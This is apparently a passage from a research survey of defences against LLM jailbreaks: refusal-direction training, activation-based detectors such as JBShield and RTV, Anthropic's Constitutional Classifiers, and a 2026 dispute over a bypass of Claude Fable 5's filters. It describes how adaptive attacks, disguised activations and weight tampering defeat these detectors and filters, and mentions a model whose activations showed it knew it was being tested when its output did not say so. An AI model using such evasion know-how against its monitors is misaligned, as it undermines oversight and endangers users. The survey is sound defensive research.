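The evidence for a single direction is also weaker in other models. Qwen3-1.7B showed the same reversal, but the shift made it refuse 56% of harmless prompts. In Gemma, adding the shift raised refusal of jailbreaks from 7% to only 34%, and subtracting it did not undo the defence. Phi-4-reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B gave partial results, with some empty or unusable output.

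### Varying the words of a refusal

If a defence depends largely on one direction in the model's activations, an attacker who can alter those activations has an easy target. Labunets linked this dependence to the stock phrases that begin most refusals in training data. Labunets found that when a small OLMo model was trained on refusals with more varied openings, it was harder to jailbreak by removing one direction.

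Labunets also followed two versions of the model throughout training. Removing the direction lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points in the version with eight different opening words and at most 37.5 points in the version with sixteen. In both, the effect peaked briefly during training and then declined, so a comparison at a single point in training could exaggerate or hide the benefit.

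The test favoured the attacker by calculating each direction from the same requests Labunets used to measure its effect. Removing a direction calculated from other requests might do less damage. But the test also limited the attacker to removing one direction. Varied training data may not produce equally varied refusals. In a related analysis, the model's refusals began with a much narrower range of words than the responses in the dataset.

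The experiment trained the model to refuse harmless chemistry questions, so it does not show how many legitimate requests this defence would block. It also did not test rephrased requests. For now, varied wording is an easy addition to other refusal training, with some evidence that it weakens one latent-space attack.

### When the attacker has the weights

Of these methods, only circuit breakers were originally tested against both text attacks and direct changes to activations or embeddings. Latent adversarial training trains a model while its activations are disturbed, but Sheshadri and colleagues measured its effect on jailbreaks mainly with text attacks. Activation consistency training changes the model's activations on a rewritten prompt but doesn't expose it to latent-space attacks. Deliberative alignment and training on rephrased requests use only text, so neither trains the model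 to refuse when its activations are disturbed.

None of these defences has been shown to withstand an attacker who has the weights. Such an attacker can alter the embeddings of a model with circuit breakers, remove the refusal direction that latent adversarial training has sharpened, or subtract the shift that activation consistency training adds to the Qwen models. Further fine-tuning is a more general threat, because it can change the same weights that the defence changed. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how well their defence would work after further fine-tuning. When Hossain and colleagues tested tampering, even the five models with extra training against attacks became highly harmful.

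Retraining may at least slow tampering. Sheshadri and colleagues also used latent adversarial training to remove unwanted knowledge, and their models then needed substantially more examples to relearn it. The models could still relearn the knowledge, however, and the experiment did not test refusal. Developers of closed models can keep attackers away from the weights, so the results against adaptive text attacks matter more for them, and retraining can be one of several layers of protection.

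## Defences that read the model's activations

A detector checks a model's activations while the model processes a prompt and, unlike retraining, leaves the weights unchanged. If the activations resemble those of known jailbreaks, or differ too much from those of ordinary prompts, the system can block the prompt or adjust the activations before the model replies. The simplest detector is a probe, which some companies include in the filters around their products.

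The main reason to read activations is that rewording a request does not necessarily remove the signs of harm inside the model, as the role-play experiments showed. A filter that reads only the text may depend on features that a new wording lacks. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that blocks improbable sequences of words. On three open models, it caught every adversarial suffix, because suffixes are mostly gibberish. It caught at most 67% of AutoDAN's fluent prompts, and none of them on one model. A linear probe on the same models' activations caught 32% to 99% of the AutoDAN prompts.

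Defences that read the model's activations usually need white-box access. They work only if the activations reflect that the request is harmful, and disguising the request as code can prevent this.

### JBShield's two-concept test

The detector JBShield, by Zhang and colleagues, looks for both the toxic concept (harmful versus harmless) and the jailbreak concept (jailbreak versus plain harmful request) in a prompt's activations. To calibrate the detector for one type of attack, the researchers used 30 harmless prompts, 30 plain harmful ones and 30 jailbreaks of that type. For each concept, they chose the layer at which the two kinds of prompt differed most. A new prompt *x* then gets two scores:

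toxic score = cos(*h*(*x*) − *b*, *t*)

jailbreak score = cos(*g*(*x*) − *m*, *j*)

Here *h*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) are the activations of the prompt's last token at the two chosen layers, *b* is the average activation for harmless prompts, *m* is the average for plain harmful prompts, and *t* and *j* are the directions of the toxic and jailbreak concepts. JBShield flags the prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds.

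In the invented two-number model used earlier, the average activation was (2, 1) for harmless requests and (8, 9) for harmful ones, so the toxic direction is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the jailbreak direction is (0.8, −0.6), both tests use the same layer, and both thresholds are 0.5.

| Prompt | Activation | Toxic score | Jailbreak score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | (5, 0) | 0.32 | 0.32 | No |
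| Plain harmful request | (7, 10) | 0.99 | −0.99 | No |
| Ordinary jailbreak | (12, 6) | 0.89 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Jailbreak with a weak toxic signal | (8, −2) | 0.18 | 0.60 | No |

The detector does not flag the plain harmful request, but the model should refuse that without help. The last row shows a real failure, because the detector does not flag a prompt with a strong jailbreak signal when the toxic signal is missing.

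Across nine attacks and five open models, JBShield classified 95% of prompts correctly on average. It was less accurate against PAIR, at 77% on Llama 3 8B. PAIR's varied prompts are also harder to calibrate for. With ten calibration examples of each kind of prompt, accuracy against PAIR on Mistral 7B was 55%, barely better than guessing, and with 30 it was 84%.

When JBShield flags a prompt, it can also strengthen the toxic concept in the model's activations and weaken the jailbreak concept, so that the model writes its own safe reply instead of a stock refusal. This reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

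### The re-examination of JBShield

The JBShield paper reported that even suffix attacks adapted to the detector succeeded 0% of the time on Llama 3 8B. In May 2026, Derya and Sunar tried a stronger adaptive attack on the same model. It succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, and 53.4% in the best one. These rates appear to leave out the 4% to 12% of requests for which the search produced no candidate text. Counting those as failures lowers the average to about 43%.

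JBShield failed in the way described in the last row of the table. It detected the jailbreak concept in all of the attack prompts but the toxic concept in at most 1.1% of them, and it flags a prompt only if it detects both. After recalibration with 10 to 50 examples, the detector still let the attack succeed 43.6% to 64.1% of the time. JBShield's adjustment of the activations helped more, but the attack still succeeded 23.5% to 30.7% of the time.

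The original test and the new one were both adaptive and evaluated the same defence. The difference between 0% and 46.2% came from a better attack, so a test that a paper calls "adaptive" is not necessarily a hard one.

### Representation Trajectory Verification

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which examines several layers and tokens at once. They had noticed that the similarity between the activations and the refusal direction stayed broadly stable from layer to layer for harmless prompts and for plain harmful ones. Their attack prompts, however, lay between the two groups at a middle layer and moved towards the harmful group by the last layer.

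RTV measures the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens. These 15 numbers form the prompt's profile. RTV uses 100 harmless and 100 plain harmful prompts to estimate each group's average profile and how much profiles normally vary. Unlike JBShield, it needs no examples of jailbreaks or advance information about the type of attack.

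It then calculates how far a new profile *f* is from a group's average *μ*:

*d* = √((*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*))

The matrix Σ records how much each of the 15 numbers varies within the group and which of them vary together. The Mahalanobis distance uses this matrix to measure differences in units of normal variation. Suppose a profile differs from the average by 0.2 on two unrelated numbers and matches it on the rest. If normal prompts typically vary by 0.05 on one of these numbers and by 0.2 on the other, the differences count as 4 and 1, and the distance is √(4² + 1²), or about 4.1.

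RTV calculates the prompt's distance to both groups and flags the prompt if the smaller distance is above a threshold that about 5% of normal prompts exceed. Normal prompts include plain harmful requests, which RTV leaves to the model to refuse. The median distance was 2.7 for both harmless and plain harmful prompts, and 7.1 for the prompts that had defeated JBShield.

The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, was 0.99. The curve plots the share of jailbreaks caught against the share of normal prompts wrongly flagged as the threshold changes. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak scores higher than a randomly chosen normal prompt, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. For example, if three jailbreaks score 9, 7 and 3 and two normal prompts score 4 and 2, the jailbreak scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC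 is about 0.83.

AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. RTV caught all 164 attack prompts at the threshold that wrongly flags 5% of normal prompts, and 133 of them (81%) at the threshold that wrongly flags 1%. Wrongly flagging even 1% of normal prompts can matter on a service with millions of users, and 5% would be hard to accept. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, about 98% of the prompts RTV flagged at the 5% setting would be false alarms, even if it caught every jailbreak.

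### RTV and semantic bypasses

The AUROC comes from adversarial suffixes alone, but Derya and Sunar also tested RTV on nine standard attacks, including several semantic bypasses. They used 50 prompts for each attack and set the threshold at a 5% false positive rate.

| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Handmade prompts that users shared online | 91% | 96% |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 77% | 58% |
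| Evolved wording (AutoDAN) | 97% | 72% |
| Split and reassembled request (DrAttack) | 97% | 100% |
| Indirect clues to the goal (Puzzler) | 99% | 100% |
| Translation into Zulu | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial suffix (GCG) | 98% | 88% |
| Template with an optimised suffix (SAA) | 100% | 100% |
| Encoded text (Base64) | 97% | 100% |

RTV matched or beat JBShield on six attacks without being given examples of any of them. It did worst on PAIR and AutoDAN, the two that automatically search for fluent wording. Derya and Sunar explain that PAIR's prompts are hard for any detector of this type to catch because they sound natural and produce profiles close to those of harmless prompts.

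They also attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design. The best adaptive attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. Most searches used nearly all the steps allowed, but the few that succeeded did so fairly early, so allowing more steps might not have helped much. The researchers attribute this resistance to the attacker's conflicting aims, since the text has to suppress refusal while keeping a normal profile across several layers and tokens.

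These adaptive attacks all optimised text token by token, and none was a semantic bypass. An attacker may face no such conflict if the model already represents a fluent rewrite as harmless. PAIR was not designed to evade RTV, yet 42% of its prompts did. The model might still have refused some of those prompts, so 42% is not an attack success rate. Still, the 7% figure applies only to the kind of attacker tested. All the experiments used Llama 3 8B.

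### Following refusal across layers and tokens

Many detectors read only the last token's activations, because these can draw on the whole prompt. Hu and colleagues tested whether the last token is the best one to read. They wrote 40 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. For each pair, they copied activations from the harmful request into the model's processing of the harmless one, one token and a few layers at a time, and recorded when this made the model refuse.

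The copied activations caused the most refusals when they came from the intermediate layers, at the harmful word or the tokens immediately after it. The effect then weakened and recovered only partly at the last token. A detector that reads only the last token therefore misses the strongest signal.

The researchers' own detector, SALO (Sparse Activation Localization Operator), is a small neural network that scans a grid of activations covering several layers and every token of the prompt. It looks for local patterns and keeps only the strongest response to each. When the researchers averaged the responses instead, detection of AutoDAN on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 100% to 0%, presumably because the signal occupies only a few positions in a long prompt.

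Hu and colleagues trained SALO on about 5,500 harmful and harmless prompts, after removing any marked as jailbreaks. They set the threshold so that SALO flagged 10% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which are written to sound dangerous. The table shows the lowest and highest detection rates across three open models with seven or eight billion parameters.

| Attack | Linear probe | SALO |
|---|---|---|
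| Plain harmful request | 93–99% | 98–99% |
| Opening of the reply supplied | 68–97% | 99% |
| Adversarial suffix (GCG) | 64–83% | 85–97% |
| Evolved wording (AutoDAN) | 32–99% | 99–100% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, SALO detected 98% of plain requests but only 85% of those with suffixes. In theory, the evidence SALO uses should still be present when a suffix is added, because text after a request cannot change the activations at the request itself. If both tests used the same requests, the suffix tokens must sometimes have lowered SALO's overall score.

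This reasoning does not extend to rewording, which changes the request's tokens or puts new text in front of it. SALO's results on AutoDAN are encouraging, but AutoDAN was the only semantic bypass in the comparison. The comparison did not include PAIR, the other fluent attack that caused problems for RTV.

In an adaptive test with optimised suffixes, SALO caught 84.3% of the prompts, and the attack succeeded 7% of the time. Prompts that evaded the detector had often lost their original meaning, so the model had no harmful request to answer. However, the attack prioritised evasion over getting a harmful answer, and an attack that balanced the two better might succeed more often. Hu and colleagues also warn that SALO may miss encoded requests whose harmful meaning the model does not recognise.

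### Separating the goal from its framing

A semantic bypass changes only how the attacker frames a goal, so a detector might work better if it could examine the framing separately. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, trained a small network to convert an activation into two shorter lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. They used pairs of prompts that shared either a goal or a framing, but not both, and trained the network to make the corresponding lists similar. The two lists together also had to contain enough information to reconstruct the original activation.

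The FrameShield detector uses only the framing list. It learns what framing is normal from about 1,200 harmless prompts, then flags any prompt whose framing is too unusual. The threshold is meant to let through about 95% of harmless prompts. Because FrameShield doesn't rely on a list of forbidden goals, it should also work on harmful goals it wasn't trained on.

Farzam and colleagues compared FrameShield with JBShield on eight open models, using a test set they built by varying the goals and framings of existing prompts. The version of FrameShield that chooses its layer for each model was correct 74% to 94% of the time, and JBShield was correct 59% to 75% of the time. JBShield had averaged 95% in its developers' tests, so its accuracy depends heavily on which prompts it classifies. On a smaller set of original PAIR prompts, a simpler version of FrameShield was more accurate than JBShield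 on three of four models. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed jailbreaks and false positives, equalled JBShield's on one model and was lower on the other three.

Goal and framing were also far from fully separated. In Llama 3 8B, the framing of a prompt accounted for 22% of the variation in the framing list, and the goal accounted for 18%. The main results include these figures for three other models, and the pattern was similar. Some of FrameShield's success may therefore come from information about the goal.

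Even with perfect separation, a detector that judges framing alone could flag a novelist who presents an innocent request in an unusual way, and miss attackers who simply say they have permission, as many did in Cisco Talos's logs. The main experiments do not include an adaptive attack.

### How detectors compare with other defences

Xu and colleagues tested five kinds of defence against the same 13 attacks on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. One defence, Hidden State Guard, classifies prompts by reading the model's activations. The table gives the defence success rate, the share of otherwise successful attacks that each defence stopped. Each cell lists Mistral first and Llama second, and the averages weight all attacks equally.

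| Defence | Average of 13 attacks | Conversational steering | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads activations (Hidden State Guard) | 88%, 92% | 32%, 46% | 20%, 49% |
| Retrains the model (circuit breakers) | 71%, 77% | 63%, 24% | 86%, 78% |
| Checks the prompt's text (LlamaGuard) | 69%, 58% | 21%, 52% | 87%, 72% |
| Adds a safety reminder (SelfReminder) | 31%, 91% | 15%, 62% | 78%, 95% |
| Rewrites the answer (Aligner) | 45%, 39% | 65%, 2% | 34%, 51% |

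Hidden State Guard had the best average on both models because it stopped nearly all attempts for most of the attacks. On Mistral, it stopped every persuasion attempt that would otherwise have succeeded, while LlamaGuard stopped only 33% of them. On Llama, Hidden State Guard's average was only a point higher than that of a simple safety reminder, which requires no access to activations. The reminder was much less effective on Mistral, whose refusal training is weaker.

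On Mistral, the guard performed worst against translation, and on both models it did worse against translation than every other defence. The guard depends on the model's representation of harm, which may be weaker in less common languages. LlamaGuard stopped far more translated requests, so the two approaches could complement each other. None of the five defences stopped more than 65% of otherwise successful conversational steering attempts on either model.

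Hidden State Guard added about 3.2 seconds to each request in these tests, compared with 0.8 for LlamaGuard and nearly 30 for rewriting the answer. Much of that time went to running an extra model with seven billion parameters. Xu and colleagues classify the defence as needing only black-box access to the protected model, so it may be reading the extra model's activations instead. If so, companies could use it with a model whose internals they cannot see, but it would depend on the two models representing harm in similar ways.

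The guard caused little or no loss of accuracy on harmless tasks, but these were mostly mathematics and logic problems, so they do not measure how often it would block a legitimate question about poisons or computer security. The 13 attacks were existing ones that nobody had adapted to the guard, and Xu and colleagues call for tests with attacks designed to deceive such detectors.

### Disguised activations

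In 2024, Bailey and colleagues showed that attackers can make a model's activations look harmless to a detector while the model still produces harmful output. According to Derya and Sunar, the detectors that Bailey's team defeated included some that applied the Mahalanobis distance to raw activations containing thousands of numbers. Monitoring more numbers is therefore not enough to make a detector robust.

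RTV computes the same distance from only 15 numbers, each related to the refusal direction, and Derya and Sunar suggest that this makes it harder to evade. They did not test it against the earlier attack, which changes input embeddings and so mainly threatens open-weight models. In any case, someone who runs such a model on their own computer can switch the detector off.

### Monitors that turn activations into text

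A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, such as harmful requests. A written description of an activation could also reveal a problem that nobody had thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic developed for this purpose.

The method uses two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards them when the reconstruction is close to the original. Leaving out important information makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours informative descriptions.

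Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, but they became more informative during training on three Claude models, according to several measures. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed that the model's activations sometimes indicated it was being tested when its output did not mention this. The researchers checked such findings with other methods, since a fluent description can still be wrong.

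Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This gives Anthropic a more urgent reason to develop tools that read activations, because monitors that read only a model's words may miss more of what leads to its behaviour. The team is mainly concerned with misconduct by the model itself, so its experience is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. Anthropic already runs monitors based on activation-to-text tools in its products, but as of December 2026 the team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

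## Filters and monitoring around deployed models

A filter is a separate program that checks the text going into and coming out of a model, so it can stop a harmful answer even after a jailbreak has overcome the model's own training. Filters also make the model more expensive to run and block some harmless requests. Much of the work published on filters since 2025 has tried to reduce both problems without making the filters easier to bypass.

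### Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (January 2025) describe a way to build filters from written rules. The method starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should allow and block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals.

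A language model without refusal training then writes requests that cover all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers translate these examples, paraphrase them, and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the filter learns to recognise the same content in many forms. They also add a large amount of ordinary harmless text to limit false positives. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new training data.

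The original system had two classifiers, both language models fine-tuned for this task. The input classifier read the prompt. The output classifier read the reply as the model wrote it and, after each token, estimated how likely the complete reply was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the reply. Users could therefore read the reply as it appeared, but the system could not take back text they had already seen.

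To test a prototype, the researchers invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, with rewards of up to $15,000. The testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When the answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, nobody succeeded on more than six questions.

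A filter can classify text correctly and still fail because of the system around it. In one report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak, the classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

The prototype refused far more requests than later versions, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons. In an automated test, a model with the new filters refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The filters raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, not on this version.

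### Reading the prompt and reply together

Each classifier in the original design had a weakness. An attacker could scatter a request through a longer text so that the input classifier did not recognise it, then have the model disguise its reply. The output classifier sometimes could not interpret the disguised reply because it did not have access to the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found that attackers could exploit both weaknesses in practice, although such attacks can greatly reduce the model's accuracy.

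A single exchange classifier replaced the two classifiers. It checks the prompt, then continuously checks the reply in the context of that prompt as the model writes it. Coded language that seems innocent in a reply is easier to recognise next to the prompt that introduced it.

Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the old design over 695,000 queries, or 0.0187 per thousand. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if the attack succeeded on more than five of eight target questions. In the exchange classifier, they found two over 226,000 queries, or 0.0089 per thousand. At the old rate, they would have found about four, so luck could explain much of the difference.

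The time testers needed also suggests an improvement. Four attacks on the old design passed on all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each. Only one attack on the exchange classifier passed on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. However, the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old design.

### A cheap first stage

Most requests have nothing to do with weapons, so running the best available classifier on all of them wastes compute. Cunningham and colleagues next added a smaller classifier that screens every exchange and escalates the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the larger one.

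The saving is easy to calculate. Let the larger classifier cost 1 unit per exchange. The smaller one costs about a third as much, so the average cost per exchange is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

or 43% of the cost of running the larger classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43 units, about 77%, because it handles all the traffic. The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. The cascade by itself would explain a factor of only about 2.3, and the rest came from newer models and more efficient software.

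A two-stage design also lets the first stage raise more false alarms, because each one only leads to a second check. If the first stage were the only filter, flagging 10% of traffic would make the product unusable. But an attack that gets past the first stage never reaches the second, so the researchers set the first stage to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from their internal tests and accepted the extra false alarms.

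Testers in Anthropic's bounty programme found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of the five worked on all eight questions. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools. If a bounty programme finds no universal jailbreak, that is therefore only limited evidence that none exists.

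Experts and bug bounty participants may find different kinds of attacks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes public programmes as producing many varied reports, and specialist teams as better at finding complex attacks that require deep technical knowledge. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models.

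### Probes as the first stage

Since the first stage used most of the computation, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which reads activations the guarded model already computes. They estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

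The first stage, a probe, now uses almost no compute. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the calculated average compute per exchange fell from 0.43 units to about 0.055, which matches the reported eightfold reduction.

Training a probe to classify unfinished replies is harder than training it to classify complete ones, because each training example has a single label, harmful or harmless, for the whole exchange. A harmful answer may begin with the same innocuous introduction as a harmless one. If every token counted equally, that introduction would appear under both labels, and the probe would learn to rate it as 50% likely to be harmful.

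To avoid this, the researchers weight each token by how harmful the probe currently thinks the text is at that point:

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z*ₛ)

Here *z*ₜ is the probe's score at token *t*, and the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose three tokens in an answer have scores of −2, −2 and 3. The third gets about 99% of the weight, so the label mostly affects what the probe learns there, and the probe can still give the opening low scores. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises any high score. The researchers also average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training, so that a single odd word does not count as evidence of harm.

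When the probe escalates an exchange, the final decision uses a weighted average of its score and the larger classifier's, with slightly more weight on the probe. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, this combination missed fewer attacks than either method alone. The larger classifier's judgements correlated less with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's, which helps to explain the gain. The researchers chose the weights that gave the best results on the test data, which biases the comparison towards the combination, but equal weights did almost as well. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

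### Results for the four designs

Testers made about 198,000 attempts to jailbreak the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and it did not pass on all eight questions. At the old design's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities.

| Design | Running cost | High-risk findings per 1,000 queries | Bounty attacks that passed on all eight questions | Refusals on real traffic |
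|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 28% | 0.0088 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is far too large to be measurement error. The evidence on robustness is weaker because the counts are small, the designs guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the target questions and bounty rules between the second and third designs. Even so, all three later designs had less than half the old rate of high-risk findings, and luck is less likely to explain three such results than one.

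Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025 to measure refusals, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. That is about a third less than the 0.073% refused by their own implementation of the old design. They compare the rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which suggests a reduction of about 87%, but their own implementation is the closer comparison. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

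A flag rate also differs from a false positive rate, since some of the flagged queries were presumably harmful. The average rate over all users can be much lower than the rate among the few who work on chemistry or biology. Flagging one query in 2,000 is a small inconvenience if the flags are spread randomly across users, but a serious one if the same laboratory is flagged repeatedly.

### Filters at other companies

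OpenAI also uses two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first identifies topics with a high potential for harm, such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then examines only the exchanges on those topics. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead. Identifying topics is simpler than detecting jailbreak attempts, but a topic filter also sends legitimate biology questions to the second stage.

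Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which allows a rough comparison that includes Google. Because they tested each commercial product as a whole, the results do not show how much of the difference came from filters and how much from refusal training.

### Monitoring across many queries

The UK AI Security Institute later defeated both Constitutional Classifiers and the input filter for OpenAI's GPT-5 with a fully automated attack, which it describes in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*. The institute had already jailbroken every model it had tested, though it found that some safeguards took more time, effort and expertise to break than before.

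The institute probably attacked the 2025 generation of Anthropic's classifiers, though it does not name the version. It describes a system that had withstood more than 3,700 hours of human testing with only one fully successful attack, whereas testers attacked the final 2026 design for 1,736 hours without complete success. The result therefore does not show how well the 2026 design, which uses a probe, would have done.

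The filter was the main obstacle in these attacks. The institute used a basic human-written jailbreak to get past the models' own refusals, and says that such jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers.

The automated attack needed about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's. A filter that judges each exchange separately may block most of these queries, but each decision still gives the attacker a little information. The institute therefore recommends that developers use "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions, and doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough.

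Such patterns should be easy to see. If a filter flags one ordinary query in 2,000, a user who sends 1,000 queries will on average trigger it less than once. A user who triggers it hundreds of times is probably either attacking the filter or doing specialised work that it handles badly, and closer inspection can show which. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have banned accounts with so many flags, but the institute's accounts were exempt. Both companies have since added measures against this attack.

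Attackers can respond by spreading their queries over many accounts, so the monitor also has to recognise related queries from apparently unrelated users. The same ability could help against people who split a harmful project into innocent questions and send them in separate sessions, as some of the attackers in Cisco Talos's logs did. Both uses require the developer to keep records long enough to compare them. Anthropic requires customers to accept 30 days of data retention for Fable 5, and acknowledges in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this hurts its relations with customers.

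### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was released for general use with filters meant to block such uses. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

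Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the technique led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US Treasury Secretary with concerns that the models could be jailbroken, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

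The next day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that placed both models under export controls. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that the controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreign nationals inside it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that the law is unsettled on whether a company "exports" anything when a foreign user sends a prompt and receives a reply.

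Over the following two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, that is, the risk that they would reach the wrong users. Fable 5 was available again on July 1.

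Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. This figure is a static result for one known method, and an attacker who can retry freely needs only one success. Anthropic adds that the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

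### The dispute over how serious the bypass was

On the government's side, David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak of the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. As Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports, he argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon should be considered serious. He also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) likewise reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

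Anthropic called the bypass narrow. In a statement on June 12, it said that the evidence it had received showed only the model reading a particular codebase and fixing flaws in it, which defenders do every day. When it later tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything, and that the first call from officials gave no details and asked the company to take the model down within 90 minutes.

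These accounts partly concern different things. Anthropic's tests show what Amazon's demonstration produced, while the officials worried about what others might produce with the same technique. A technique that revealed only simple flaws in one codebase might reveal worse ones in another. Anthropic denies that the technique exposed any capability unique to Mythos, but it had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

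The government has supported its view with less public evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the government makes independent assessments and named CAISI as responsible for them, but he gave no technical findings. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review.

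The order is weak evidence about the bypass, because officials may have had other reasons for it. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos. Anthropic says officials did not raise this in their conversations about the jailbreak. On the published evidence, Anthropic's claim that the demonstration itself added little is better supported than the claim that the technique unlocked everything Mythos could do. The evidence does not show what a more determined attacker could have done with the technique.

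Anthropic and the administration both knew before the release that some jailbreak was likely. An administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known one could happen and distributed the model anyway. Anthropic had said so publicly at launch, and says the government explicitly approved the release. It argued that perfect resistance is impossible, so developers should aim to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to find. Anthropic and the administration had not agreed how to decide whether this jailbreak was narrow enough.

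### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic published a draft of such a scale after the models returned. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability, then adds the scores to get a provisional level. The final level can be higher than the provisional one, for example if no quick fix exists, but not lower.

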